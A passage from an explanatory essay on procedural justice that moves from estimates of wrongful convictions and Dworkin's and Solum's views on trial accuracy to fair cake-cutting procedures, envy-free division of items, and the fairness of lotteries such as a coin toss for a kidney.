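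They therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study before it ends. Suppose 100 prisoners start on death row. One is exonerated in the first ten years, and 49 others move to ordinary prison at the end of that decade. One of the remaining 50 is exonerated in the next ten years. A simple count gives 2 per cent. But 1 per cent of those on death row were exonerated in the first decade and 2 per cent in the second, so about 3 per cent would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed (1 − 0.99 × 0.98). On the real data, the method gives 4.1 per cent after 21.4 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent.

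The estimate of 4.1 per cent assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. This is doubtful, since judges and governors may be more willing to spare people whose guilt seems uncertain. Gross and colleagues tested the assumption by supposing that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated and that those moved to ordinary prison would have had twice the average chance of exoneration. The estimate rose to 4.4 per cent. If instead a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, it would fall to 3.7 per cent. The researchers consider 4.1 per cent conservative because some innocent prisoners surely never clear their names.

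They warn against applying the figure to other crimes, where the police and prosecutors work differently. But it does discredit the error rate of 0.027 per cent that Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court gave in 2006 for American convictions in general. He had divided the known exonerations, nearly all for murder and rape, by the number of felony convictions of every kind, which assumes that all wrongful convictions for crimes such as car theft had already been discovered.

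Researchers have also looked for both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals by comparing juries' verdicts with judges' opinions. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were trying. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of the study almost fifty years later and found essentially the same rate of agreement, which they reported in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*. Bruce Spencer used the newer data in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2007) to estimate how often juries are right, without assuming that judges always are. The Innocence Project reports in *Study: Juries Often Get It Wrong* that judge and jury agreed in 77 per cent of the 271 cases, and that juries were right at most 87 per cent of the time if judges were at least as accurate.

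A figure like 87 per cent can come from how often judges and juries agree. If each is right 87 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right in 76 per cent of cases and both wrong in about 2 per cent, so they will agree in roughly 77 per cent. But their mistakes are probably not independent, because they listen to the same witnesses. A convincing liar may fool both, and the mistake then doesn't show up as a disagreement, so 87 per cent is better read as an upper limit.

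Some of the disagreement may arise because judges need less proof than juries to convict, rather than because either misreads the evidence. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, report that when judges and juries disagree, the jury is overwhelmingly the more lenient. If a judge and a jury both put the probability of Peter's guilt at 0.85, a judge with an error ratio of 4 (a threshold of 0.8) will convict him, and a jury with a ratio of 10 will acquit. One of the two verdicts is factually wrong, but the judge and jury disagree only about *b*.

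### What accuracy a defendant can claim

Because courts make mistakes, Peter might demand a better trial. In "Principle, Policy, Procedure", an essay in his book, Dworkin asks whether people who have a right not to be convicted when they are innocent also have a right to the most accurate trial possible. Suppose that juries of twenty-five would be slightly more accurate than juries of twelve, but much slower and more expensive. If Peter has a right to the larger jury, every legal system in the world violates people's rights. But if he has no right to any particular level of accuracy, his right not to be convicted when innocent seems to give him little protection.

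Dworkin looks for a position in between. He begins with an imaginary society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the suffering of those it would convict by mistake against the money it would save. He finds this morally inconsistent, though not logically contradictory, and distinguishes two harms to explain why. The bare harm of a punishment is the pain, frustration and loss of liberty it causes, whether or not the person deserves it. The moral harm is the further injury of being punished unjustly, which a person suffers even if nobody ever discovers the mistake. If a community executes a sick old man whom it wrongly believes to be a traitor, the bare harm may be small, because he had little time left, but the moral harm is very great. A society that refuses to frame innocent people whatever the benefits must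 believe in moral harm. It can't plausibly hold that this harm disappears when the conviction is an honest mistake, yet its cost-benefit analysis leaves the harm out.

Dworkin also uses moral harm to explain why conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Convicting whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 0.5 would minimise the expected number of mistakes. Communities that set a higher threshold accept more mistakes overall in order to have fewer wrongful convictions, which do greater moral harm than wrongful acquittals.

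This raises the opposite problem of how a society can justify saving money on trials at all. Most people would refuse to frame one man for robbery even if it prevented a hundred other robberies. If a mistaken conviction were just as bad as framing someone, they would also have to refuse any saving that led to one more mistaken conviction. Dworkin replies with two principles. First, a political decision must treat citizens as equals, so it must not deliberately expose some to a much greater risk of moral harm than others. Second, carrying out a decision that was fair when the community made it is not a new decision that must affect everyone equally. Similarly, people who reasonably agreed to a coin toss can't object when one of them loses. When a legislature settles on juries of twelve, everyone runs some risk of a wrongful conviction and shares in the savings. A court that later tries Peter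 before twelve jurors is only applying that decision, whereas officials who frame him have singled him out.

Dworkin concludes that defendants have two rights. The first is a right to procedures that give moral harm its correct weight. A court would clearly violate this right if it decided cases by tossing a coin or shut the accused out of his own trial. The second is a right to consistency, which means a court can't treat wrongful conviction as less serious in their case than the rest of the community's law does. He thinks juries probably came to have twelve members by historical accident. But where a conviction requires a unanimous verdict, cutting juries to six in serious cases would violate the right to consistency, because it would remove protection that the law has long provided.

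Reasonable people disagree about how much weight moral harm should have, and Dworkin would generally leave the matter to a majority vote. He thinks the correct weight is an objective moral matter, so the voters, like the three cousins, may decide fairly and still be mistaken. He considers the vote fair because everyone bears the risk more or less equally. Dworkin admits that this is never quite true, since rich and poor people face different charges, but he would abandon majority rule only if the extra risk were great for particular individuals. This seems too lenient. If the police stop young men from one district far more often than anyone else, the majority saves money largely by putting those young men at risk. If Peter is one of them, it is much less convincing to tell him that the rule was fair to him when it was adopted.

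Only some official mistakes involve this kind of harm. In one of Dworkin's examples, the British government built a road through part of Birmingham after refusing to let objectors challenge its traffic forecasts, which turned out to be wrong. Nobody had a right that the road not be built, so he thinks the government could decide how much of a hearing to hold by weighing costs and benefits. But when the law entitles someone to social security, an official who mistakenly stops her payments takes away something she has a right to, and the procedure must give that injustice its own weight.

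### Why the loser should accept a mistake

Even a trial that met all of Dworkin's conditions could go wrong, and the loser might know it. A court might order a woman to pay for a car crash when she knows that she was at home in bed. Solum asks why someone in her position should regard the judgment as binding, and he calls this the hard question of procedural justice. A correct judgment could draw its authority from the law it applies, but this one misapplies the law. Solum concludes that its authority can come only from a just procedure, which for him requires a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost as well as a meaningful chance to take part. He points out that even a perfectly accurate system would be monstrous if everyone with a dispute had to devote their whole life to it.

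The woman can object if the court failed to strike a reasonable balance. For example, it may have let her speak but refused to spend five minutes on phone records that would have shown where she was. If it looked at everything it reasonably could and still reached the wrong outcome, Solum's answer is persuasive. She and the other driver need some way to end the dispute, and she would expect him to pay if he had lost.

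Solum is writing about civil cases, and his argument is harder to apply to Peter. He notes that criminal courts mostly act on people by force, while a civil judgment tells the parties what they must do. An innocent Peter may have reason to appeal instead of escaping, but it is hard to see why he should agree that he belongs in prison. If the real burglar confesses, the state ought to release Peter however fair his trial was. Poama's view fits this case better. He rejects the claim that international criminal courts can earn their legitimacy simply by being fair, and argues that following the proper procedure doesn't justify a verdict, though it keeps the verdict from being unjustified. He adds that procedures let people reconstruct how a court reached its decision, so that they can find a mistake and sometimes correct it.

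### When the law itself is unclear

Sometimes everyone agrees about what happened but disagrees about the law. Suppose Peter admits breaking into a camper van that its owners had parked for the winter, and he is charged under a law that forbids breaking into "a dwelling". No earlier case covers camper vans, and good lawyers disagree about whether this one counts as a dwelling.

On Hart's view, the word "dwelling" is open-textured, and the camper van is a borderline case. The existing law permits either answer, so the judge has to choose, and her choice makes a small piece of new law. On this view, part of Peter's trial is quasi-pure, with two allowed answers.

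Dworkin disagrees. Even when the law is unsettled, he observes, each side's lawyer claims that the client is entitled to win, not merely that the public would benefit. He thinks judges do, and should, decide such cases by asking who is entitled to win. He also argues that questions of law without a right answer are very rare in a developed legal system, because one answer will usually fit and justify the existing law better than the other. On his view, a trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice on questions of law as well as fact.

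The way lawyers argue is weak evidence that there is a right answer. They would probably argue the same way if there were none, since an advocate gains little by telling the judge that she is free to decide either way. A stronger argument is that if the judge creates the rule during the trial, Peter goes to prison under a rule that didn't exist when he broke into the van. Hart's defenders can reply that the law was unsettled at the time, so Peter could not have relied on it being in his favour. That reply might satisfy two companies disputing a contract, but it is less likely to satisfy someone facing prison. A legal system could avoid the problem by acquitting whenever a criminal law is unclear, but that rule would itself give cases like Peter's a right answer.

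Disagreement among good lawyers does not show that Hart is right either, because there may be an answer that nobody can prove, as with the ring. The two views differ little in practice. Hart and Dworkin would both expect the judge to hear argument, give reasons, and think again if someone found an old case about a houseboat. But if there is nothing more to find and two careful judges decide identical cases in opposite ways, Hart can say that both did their job properly, while Dworkin would say that one of them denied somebody a verdict they were entitled to.

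### Sentencing

If the court convicts Peter, it must still choose a punishment. Poama counts proportion between the offence and the punishment as part of what makes a criminal court's decision correct, which rules out life imprisonment for stealing a radio or a small fine for murder. But it is hard to believe that a burglary deserves exactly 26 months in prison and that 27 would be unjust. Sentencing is therefore a more convincing example of an allowed range than the camper van case, where Dworkin can argue that one side had the better legal argument.

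A sentence within the range can still be unfair compared with another. If Peter gets two years and an equally guilty accomplice gets four, the accomplice has a complaint even if four years would have been acceptable for both. Dworkin suggests that a fair society might require the punishments for different crimes to be consistent according to some reasonably objective view of how serious the crimes are, and the same reasoning applies to people who commit a crime together. A guideline published in advance could set three years for both of them. Three years would then be right only because the guideline had set it, like the £2,000 for the library.

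In principle, the sentence depends on the crime and not on how sure the jury was. If the threshold for conviction is 0.91, a probability of guilt of 0.92 leads to a conviction, and so does one of 0.999. In practice, doubt sometimes affects the punishment. Gross and colleagues cite interviews with jurors in capital cases in which lingering doubt about guilt was the best available predictor of a life sentence instead of death. This is understandable, since a court can release a living prisoner if the conviction turns out to be wrong. But courts and lawyers look much less hard for mistakes once a prisoner no longer faces execution, so an innocent person who is spared because of jurors' doubt may be less likely ever to be found innocent.

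## Fair division, where the standard leaves several outcomes open

When people with equal claims divide something, many outcomes may be acceptable from the start, whereas a court chooses from a range only at sentencing, after a verdict that has one right answer. Rawls's cake was a special case because he assumed that equal slices were the fair ones. If half of the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, two people can each get the piece they prefer. The theory of fair division is the study of which divisions are fair when tastes differ and how people can reach them. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have worked on it since the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus wrote about the subject in 1948. The cake stands for anything that people can split at any point, such as land or hours on a shared machine.

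### Four tests of a division

Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to such a cake, and each spreads 100 points over it. Ann gives the chocolate half 60 and the vanilla half 40, while Ben gives them 20 and 80. Part of a flavour is worth the same part of its points, so half of the chocolate is worth 30 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Researchers mostly use four tests:

- A division among *n* people is proportional if each gets at least 1/*n* of the whole by their own valuation. Here that means at least 50 points each.
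- It is envy-free if nobody values another's share above their own.
- It is equitable if all of them value their own shares equally.
- It is efficient if no other division would give someone more without giving someone else less.

With two people, the first two tests are equivalent, because if Ann values her share at 50 or more, she values Ben's at 50 or less. Otherwise, a division can pass some tests and fail others. If Ann and Ben each take half of the chocolate and half of the vanilla, both have 50, and the division is proportional, envy-free and equitable. But it isn't efficient, because if Ann swapped her vanilla for Ben's chocolate, she would have 60 and he would have 80. Giving Ann the whole cake is efficient, since any change would take something from her, but it fails the other three tests.

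None of the tests refers to a procedure, so each is an independent standard. But they all assume that Ann and Ben have equal claims, so they would not help with Ruth and Daniel's £10,000.

### Who cuts and who chooses

In divide-and-choose, one person cuts the cake in two and the other takes whichever piece they prefer. Suppose Ann cuts and knows nothing about Ben's tastes. The most she can guarantee herself is 50, by making two pieces that she values equally. One is five-sixths of the chocolate, and the other is everything else. Ben values these at 16.7 and 83.3, so he takes the second. If Ben cuts instead, he separates five-eighths of the vanilla, which is worth 50 to him, from the rest of the cake. Ann takes the rest, which is worth 75 to her.

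Both results are envy-free and efficient. They are efficient because Ann and Ben could both gain from a swap only if she had some vanilla and he had some chocolate, which is not the case in either division. Every cut between these two is also envy-free and efficient. For example, if Ann gets all the chocolate and a sixth of the vanilla, each values their share at 66.7, so the division is equitable as well. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007) point out in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* that divide-and-choose produces a cut at one end or the other of the interval of envy-free cuts.

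So envy-freeness and efficiency allow a range of outcomes. Ann's share can be worth anything from 50 to 75 to her, and as it rises, the value of Ben's share to him falls from 83.3 to 50. Who cuts determines which outcome they get. Both would rather choose than cut, and if someone simply makes Ben the cutter, he gets 33 points less than he would have as the chooser. He can object to being given that role even though he doesn't envy Ann's piece.

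These figures are for a cake laid out in a line, with the chocolate at one end, which Ann cuts across. If she cut it lengthwise instead, each piece would hold half of each flavour. Both pieces would still be worth 50 to her, but Ben would get only 50 too, so divide-and-choose is efficient here only because of the direction of the cut. Brams and colleagues had called the procedure efficient in an earlier version of their article. Hill (2008), in *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting*, made this point against them, using a cake of which each person wanted a different half.

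### What the cutter knows

Ann does much better if she knows that Ben values the chocolate at 20 and the vanilla at 80. She can put all the chocolate and slightly less than three-eighths of the vanilla in one piece. The other piece is then worth slightly more than 50 to Ben, so he takes it and leaves her with almost 75. If Ben were cutting and knew Ann's tastes, he could do the same and get almost 83.3.

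A cutter who doesn't know the other person's tastes would therefore rather choose, but when both people know each other's tastes, the chooser would rather cut. In *Strategic Divide and Choose*, Nicolò and Yu (2006) say that in this second case the outcome is free of envy but the procedure is not, because the chooser envies the cutter's role. They contrast this with tossing a coin for the whole cake, which treats both people alike but leaves the loser envying the winner.

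Cutting to exploit someone's tastes is risky. If Ben actually values the vanilla at 70 and the other flavour at 30, the piece Ann meant for herself is worth about 56 to him. He takes it, and she is left with five-eighths of the vanilla, worth 25 to her. She could have had 50 by ignoring his tastes.

A cutter may also have only partial information. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) treats partial information as a way of compensating an ignorant cutter, and compares the cutter to a seller who sets a price and lets the buyer choose between the goods and the money. Business partners who separate may use a similar procedure. In *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (2024), Van Essen and Wooders discuss the "Texas Shootout", a common arrangement in the United States in which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. They object that it treats equal partners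 unequally and leads to inequitable and inefficient outcomes.

### Procedures without a privileged role

Ann and Ben could toss a coin to decide who cuts. If neither knows the other's tastes, Ann gets 50 or 75 with equal chances, an average of 62.5, and Ben gets 83.3 or 50, an average of 66.7. Nicolò and Yu warn that choosing the cutter at random can be inefficient when people differ in how much they dislike risk. In this example it is inefficient even if neither minds risk, because a different cut would give Ann 65 and Ben 70 for certain.

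Other procedures remove the roles. In the symmetric version of divide-and-choose, each person privately marks the point that splits the cake into two pieces they value equally. Someone then cuts midway between the marks, and each person takes the piece that contains their own mark. With the chocolate on the left, Ann's mark is 41.7 per cent of the way along and Ben's is 68.8 per cent, so the cut is at 55.2 per cent. Ann gets 64.2 and Ben gets 71.7.

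Brams and colleagues propose a "surplus procedure". Ann and Ben tell a referee how they value every part of the cake. Each first receives the part beyond their own mark, worth 50 to them. Between the marks lies a strip that Ann values at 25 and Ben at 33.3, and the referee cuts it so that each gets the same fraction of what the whole strip is worth to them. Here the fraction is 60 per cent, which gives Ann another 15 and Ben another 20. (A further rule applies when the fraction would be below half.)

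| Procedure, if everyone is honest | What Ann gets | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben of his share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cuts, Ben chooses | 5/6 of the chocolate | 50 | 83.3 |
| Cut midway between the marks | The chocolate and about 1/10 of the vanilla | 64.2 | 71.7 |
| Surplus procedure | The chocolate and 1/8 of the vanilla | 65 | 70 |
| Equitable cut | The chocolate and 1/6 of the vanilla | 66.7 | 66.7 |
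| Ben cuts, Ann chooses | The chocolate and 3/8 of the vanilla | 75 | 50 |

Someone who thinks fairness requires equitability will deny that this is a range, since only one row is equitable. Brams and colleagues mention an egalitarian argument for the equitable cut, that both people should gain the same from the strip. They also mention an argument for their own procedure, that the person who values the strip more should gain more from it. They don't try to decide between the two. Equitability calls for more caution than envy-freeness, though. Ann and Ben each gave the cake 100 points because the method required it. Ben may love cake while Ann cares little for it, so equal scores of 66.7 do not show that they are equally well off. Whether Ann envies Ben depends only on her own comparison of the two pieces.

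The equitable cut also rewards lying. Ann could report her true mark but claim that the strip next to it was worth almost nothing to her. To keep her score level with Ben's, the referee would have to give her nearly all of that strip, and her piece would be worth almost 75 by her true values. Brams and colleagues prove that under the surplus procedure a cautious person who knows nothing about the other can't be sure of gaining by a lie. Symmetry removes the advantage of a role, but someone who knows about the other person can still gain by lying. If Ann knows where Ben's mark is, she can put hers just to the left of it and get almost 75 under either symmetric procedure. If both try this, their marks swap places. Under the midway rule Ben then receives the mostly chocolate piece, worth 28.3 to him, and Ann receives the vanilla one, worth 35.8 to her.

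Nicolò and Yu designed a symmetric procedure for people who do know each other's tastes. Ann proposes a cut. Ben can take either piece, which ends the procedure, or propose a different cut that would give him more. Ann can then take either of the pieces he proposed. If she doesn't, each keeps whatever both proposals would have given them, and they start again on the strip between the two cuts. If both play as well as they can, the result is the same whoever makes the first proposal.

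### Three or more people

With three people, a proportional division may leave someone envious. Suppose Cara values the whole cake at 100, her own share at 34, Ann's at 50 and Ben's at 16. By her valuation, she has more than a third of the cake, but she would still rather have Ann's piece.

In the "last diminisher" procedure for three people, one person marks off a slice that she values at exactly a third of the whole. Each of the others in turn may trim it, and the last person to trim it must take it. If nobody trims it, the person who marked it takes it. The remaining two then divide what is left in the same way. Each person can be sure of a third by her own valuation, but the first to leave has no say in how the other two divide the rest and may think that one of them did better than she did.

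The Selfridge–Conway procedure prevents envy among three people. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally. Ben trims the one he likes best until it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside. Cara chooses a piece first. Ben chooses next, and must take the trimmed piece if Cara has left it. Ann gets the last piece, which is never the trimmed one. So far nobody has reason for envy, since Cara had first choice, Ben had two equal favourites and Ann has one of her original thirds. Then whichever of Ben and Cara does not have the trimmed piece divides the trimmings into three parts that he or she values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks first, Ann second and the divider last. Ann won't envy the first picker, because the trimmed piece and all the trimmings together make up only one of her original thirds.

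In 2018, the only known procedure that guaranteed four people an envy-free division within a fixed number of steps could require 203 cuts. A group may reasonably prefer a proportional procedure that everyone can follow, even if it could leave someone envious.

The tests can also conflict. In an example from Brams and colleagues, three people must each get a single unbroken piece of a cake. The first two prefer both ends to the middle, the first more strongly than the second, and the third likes every part equally. If the first two each take the outer 30 per cent at one end, they value their shares at 42 and 36 out of 100, while the third values the middle at 40. Nobody envies anybody, but the division is not equitable. To equalise the values, the second person would need a longer end piece than the first, who would then envy it. The three therefore have to decide for themselves which test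 matters more.

Roles can still be removed as the number of people grows, but it gets harder. Chèze (2018), in *Don't cry to be the first! Symmetric fair division algorithms exist*, starts with any envy-free procedure and calculates the division it would produce for every possible order of participants. A fixed rule then selects one of these divisions, beginning with those that need the fewest cuts. The candidates are the same whatever order people arrive in, so nobody gains or loses by their place. Three people require six calculations, and ten require more than 3.6 million. Chèze also gives a symmetric procedure that guarantees only proportional shares, for which the number of questions grows roughly with the cube of the number of people. He notes that some well-known proportional procedures can give different values to two people with identical tastes.

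### How people judge and use the procedures

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, tested eight versions of these procedures on about 130 people at the University of Essex, most of them undergraduates. The cake was a line on a screen, worth 120 points, and participants earned money for their points. They played each version seven times against computer players that always answered honestly, though participants weren't told this. In the last two rounds they could see how the other players valued the cake.

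Participants quickly learned to exploit divide-and-choose. As cutters they could guarantee themselves 60 points by making equal pieces. They averaged 68 in the first round and 82 in the fifth, by which time they had seen which pieces the other player took. In the seventh round, when they could see the other player's values on the screen, they averaged 89. But about 80 per cent of them at some point made a cut that was plainly worse for them than another they could have made, given what they had seen in earlier rounds.

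These gambles sometimes left participants envious even under procedures that prevent envy among honest players. This happened in 7 per cent of rounds of divide-and-choose, 18 per cent of rounds of the symmetric version and 29 per cent of rounds of Selfridge–Conway. Under the procedures that guarantee only proportional shares, participants were envious in 49 to 93 per cent of rounds. In a questionnaire, 82 per cent of participants called divide-and-choose fair or very fair and 88 per cent said so of the symmetric version, compared with 43 and 47 per cent for the two proportional procedures for which they answered the same question.

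This is good evidence that people care about envy and not only about getting a proportional share. It is weaker evidence about whether they mind unequal roles. Participants were always the cutters, and their opponents never tried to outwit them, so those who rated divide-and-choose had mostly got good results from it. A chooser who kept getting barely half of the cake from a well-informed cutter might rate it differently. The researchers also labelled Selfridge–Conway "Super Fair" on the screen, which they admit may have influenced participants.

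Nearly half the participants (48 per cent) said they would rather have bargained directly with the others, and 29 per cent preferred the procedures. Some thought that whoever had the worst piece could have persuaded the others to give up a little. Earlier experiments that Kyropoulou and colleagues review gave mixed results on whether elaborate procedures are worth the trouble. In one, such procedures beat divide-and-choose when people followed the rules honestly but lost most of their advantage once people could act strategically. In another, simple methods such as taking turns produced fairer results.

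### Things that people cannot cut

Ruth and Daniel's clock has no envy-free division, because whoever loses the toss would still rather have the clock. When there are several things to share, researchers have looked for weaker tests that at least one division can always meet.

A division is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if anyone who envies another person would no longer do so without one of the items in the other person's share. People can achieve this by taking turns to pick, provided each person values a collection at the sum of the values of its items. If Ruth picks first, Daniel may envy her. But if we remove her first pick, he values each item he chose at least as much as the one she chose next, so he no longer envies her.

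EF1 is not very demanding, because the item left out may be a house. A stricter test, envy-freeness up to any good or EFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever item we leave out, even the least valuable. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, use an example by Plaut and Roughgarden to show that EFX can lead to waste. Suppose a piano is worth 2 to both Ruth and Daniel. A sewing box is worth 1 to her and nothing to him, and a fishing rod is worth 1 to him and nothing to her. They might toss a coin for the piano and then each take the small item they want. If Ruth wins the piano, Daniel still envies her when we leave out the sewing box, so the division fails EFX. A division passes only if the person with the piano gets nothing else and the other person takes both small items, including one that is useless to them.

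The natural division passes under a more lenient definition, which ignores items that the envious person does not want. But Mahabadi and colleagues show that the conflict can arise even when everyone wants every item. In their example, with four people and eight items, none of the 65,536 possible divisions is both EFX and efficient. EF1 is easier to combine with efficiency. When values add up across items, the division that maximises the product of everyone's values is both EF1 and efficient.

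For years nobody knew whether an EFX division always exists, even if we ignore efficiency. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, showed that it does not, using an example with three people and eight items. In their example, having one item makes another less valuable, as with two umbrellas. They also proved that an EFX division always exists for three people and seven or fewer items. A computer search produced this first counterexample. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (2026) gives compact ones that people can check by hand, in which people's tastes differ only in how the items are labelled.

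When values add up, an EFX division always exists for three people, but the question remains open for four or more. Akrami and colleagues report 2025 work showing that four people whose values add up can always reach a division in which any envy disappears once we disregard any two items. Three people can always satisfy EFX, whether or not their values add up, if they leave one item out of the division. Whether that is better than some remaining envy depends on whether they would mind losing that item. For chores, where each item is a burden, He and Tao showed in 2026 that an EFX division may not exist for four or more people, even when the burdens add up.

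### Trials and fair division compared

A trial and a division of a cake both have an independent standard, but they use it under very different conditions.

| | Criminal trial | Ann and Ben's cake |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the relevant facts | Perhaps only the defendant, whose word the court can't simply accept | Each person knows their own valuation |
| What the standard permits | One verdict | Every cut from 50 and 83.3 to 75 and 50 |
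| What an error is | Convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one | A share that its owner likes less than the other's, or a missed chance for both to gain |
| Whether the parties can check the result | A defendant may know it is wrong without being able to prove it | Each can check for envy by looking at the pieces, but not for efficiency or equitability |
| Remedy | Appeal, retrial or release | A swap, compensation or another division |

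The court has to get its information from other people, some of whom have reasons to mislead it, whereas divide-and-choose doesn't require anyone to gather information. Ben never has to say that he values vanilla at 80, because he can act on that value when he picks a piece. His half of the cake doesn't depend on Ann's honesty either, because however she cuts, one of the pieces must be worth at least 50 to him. Peter's protection against a wrongful conviction, by contrast, depends on how well the neighbour saw and how carefully the jury listened. The surplus procedure differs less from a trial, because people report their values and may lie.

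Better evidence brings a jury closer to the one correct verdict, but it wouldn't narrow the range of outcomes for Ann and Ben. Even if everyone knew exactly how the two valued every crumb, the range for Ann would still run from 50 to 75, because the limits depend on the pair's tastes and not on what anyone knows about them. People with perfect knowledge could identify the equitable cut, but they couldn't show that fairness requires it.

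Some fair-division standards can't always be met. No allocation of a single clock is envy-free, for example, so Daniel's envy after losing a fair toss doesn't indicate an error. A wrongful conviction does, because a trial always has a correct verdict. Ann has little to complain about if she risked an exploitative cut of the cake and Ben took the piece she wanted. She could have guaranteed herself an envy-free share by cutting pieces she valued equally, whereas an innocent defendant has no safe option that guarantees the right verdict.

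Ann is the best judge of whether she envies Ben, but other people have only her word for it, and she might complain in the hope of getting more. The parties to a court case have a harder time confirming the verdict on the spot, but outsiders can review it more easily because the evidence is usually open to them. An appeal court or a journalist can go through it years later.

These differences call for different remedies. Peter can't release himself, so somebody with authority has to correct the verdict. If Ann and Ben each prefer the other's piece, they can swap without asking anyone. If only Ann is envious, Ben has no reason to swap, and they may need a rule or a referee. If Ben gets 50 because he had to cut, neither a swap nor an appeal to envy-freeness will help him, because his complaint is about how he was chosen to cut. To answer it, they would have to assign the roles again or use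 a procedure without them.

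## Lotteries and fair bets, where the procedure settles what is fair

Ann and Ben could toss a coin to decide who cuts the cake, and people draw lots for many other things they can't sensibly share. James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on their famous DNA paper in *Nature*. *On Fair Lotteries* (2008), by the political theorist Peter Stone, opens with this example.

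If the toss was fair, it seems to follow that the order of the names was fair too. Rawls says much the same about the money that card players hold at the end of the evening. We can set this out as an argument with four premises:

1. No independent standard favours one of the possible outcomes over the others.
2. The background conditions are fair.
3. The procedure treats the parties fairly.
4. Somebody actually carried it out.

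Therefore the outcome is fair.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises by logic alone, but there is a good reason to accept the inference. Anyone who complains about an outcome must object to the outcome itself, the starting conditions, the procedure, or a failure to follow it. The premises rule out all four objections, so nobody has grounds for complaint. Strictly, this supports only the claim that the outcome is, in Rawls's more guarded phrase, "at least not unfair". The difference hardly matters for Watson and Crick, but matters more when the loser goes without something he badly needs.

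### One kidney and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Maya and Joe, who need it equally, have waited equally long and would benefit equally. The hospital tosses a coin and Joe loses.

Whether any standard favours one outcome depends on the facts. If a blood test shows that Maya's body would reject the kidney, Joe should have it. Even Watson and Crick's names would have had a correct order if the two had been following a rule that authors appear alphabetically. Rawls says that when people divide goods they did not produce together and nobody has a prior claim to, it is natural to share them according to desires and needs. He calls this allocative justice and contrasts it with pure procedural justice. A stranger's kidney seems to be a good of this kind, so the coin toss can settle who should have it only because Maya and Joe happen to need it equally.

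The background conditions include how people got into the draw. Suppose a third patient, Leah, needs the kidney just as much but isn't on the waiting list because her doctor never bothered to refer her. The toss may be fair between Maya and Joe, but it is unfair to Leah even if the coin is unbiased. Consent matters less here than in a card game. A card player risks his own money and can choose not to bet, whereas neither patient owns the kidney and the hospital has to give it to somebody.

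Even a coin toss requires someone to decide who gets heads. The hospital can't settle every such decision with another toss, so at some point somebody has to pick. With an even coin, it doesn't matter how they pick, provided they do it before the toss. The result must also stand. If a surgeon dislikes it and changes the toss to best of three, the surgeon has not followed the procedure the hospital announced.

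That leaves the question of why an even chance treats Maya and Joe fairly, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

### Equal chances for equal claims

The philosopher John Broome gave one answer in his 1990 article "Fairness", which Piller quotes and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, not merely when giving it to them would do some good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so the hospital would be perfectly fair to Maya and Joe if it threw the kidney away. It still shouldn't do so, because people's claims also ought to be satisfied, and saving one patient is much better than saving neither. Giving the kidney to either patient treats equal claims unequally, but tossing a coin makes this less unfair because it at least gives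 both the same chance.

Broome calls the chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers have taken him to mean that half a chance of a kidney partly satisfies a claim to it, much as half a loaf partly satisfies a claim to a loaf. Piller argues that Broome instead means that the toss partly meets the requirement to treat equal claims equally, but leaves Joe's claim wholly unsatisfied. This seems the better view, whatever Broome meant. Two people who halve a loaf have divided all of it, but when two people each get half a chance of a kidney, there is still a whole kidney to give to one of them.

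If Broome is right, the toss is not quite pure procedural justice, because there is an independent standard, equal satisfaction, which the hospital could meet only by wasting the kidney. The standard gives no reason to prefer Maya to Joe, but it implies that Joe suffers some unfairness, even though the hospital was right to accept that unfairness. When less is at stake, the unfairness may be reason enough not to hold a lottery. Broome's theory gives some support to the children in Piller's example, who want different family outings and would rather stay at home than see a brother or sister win the toss.

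It may be hard to believe that destroying a kidney would be fairer in any respect. Broome can reply that fairness is concerned with the complaint "Why her and not me?", which neither patient could make if neither had the kidney. He doesn't claim that this complaint is the most important one.

### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone defends lotteries without giving chances this role. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a lottery is appropriate when it is essential to stop bad reasons from affecting a decision. If the doctors had to choose between Maya and Joe, they would have no good reason to prefer either and might be swayed by Maya's charm or Joe's accent. A coin toss prevents this. But a lottery can also keep out good reasons, as it would if voters chose their leaders by lot, so Stone recommends one only when the bad reasons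 it excludes outweigh the good ones.

In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (2009), Stone says that a conception of justice must satisfy three conditions to support lotteries between equal claims: efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Fair treatment, he says, shows up only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good, not in who receives it.

A biased coin shows how Stone and Broome differ. Suppose the hospital's coin lands heads seven times in ten, but nobody knows this, and a nurse happens to assign heads to Maya. No bad reason affected the decision, so Stone would seem to have no objection. Broome may object because Joe's chance was only three in ten. But Broome could avoid this objection by saying that the relevant chances are those the hospital had reason to believe in, which were equal.

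Now suppose that Joe's need is greater, and a surgeon who dislikes him insists on tossing a fair coin because that will halve his chance of getting the kidney. Although no bad reason affects how the coin lands, she chose to toss it for a bad reason. So using a lottery doesn't by itself make a decision impartial. Stone can deal with this case, because his test also requires us to consider what good reasons a lottery would exclude.

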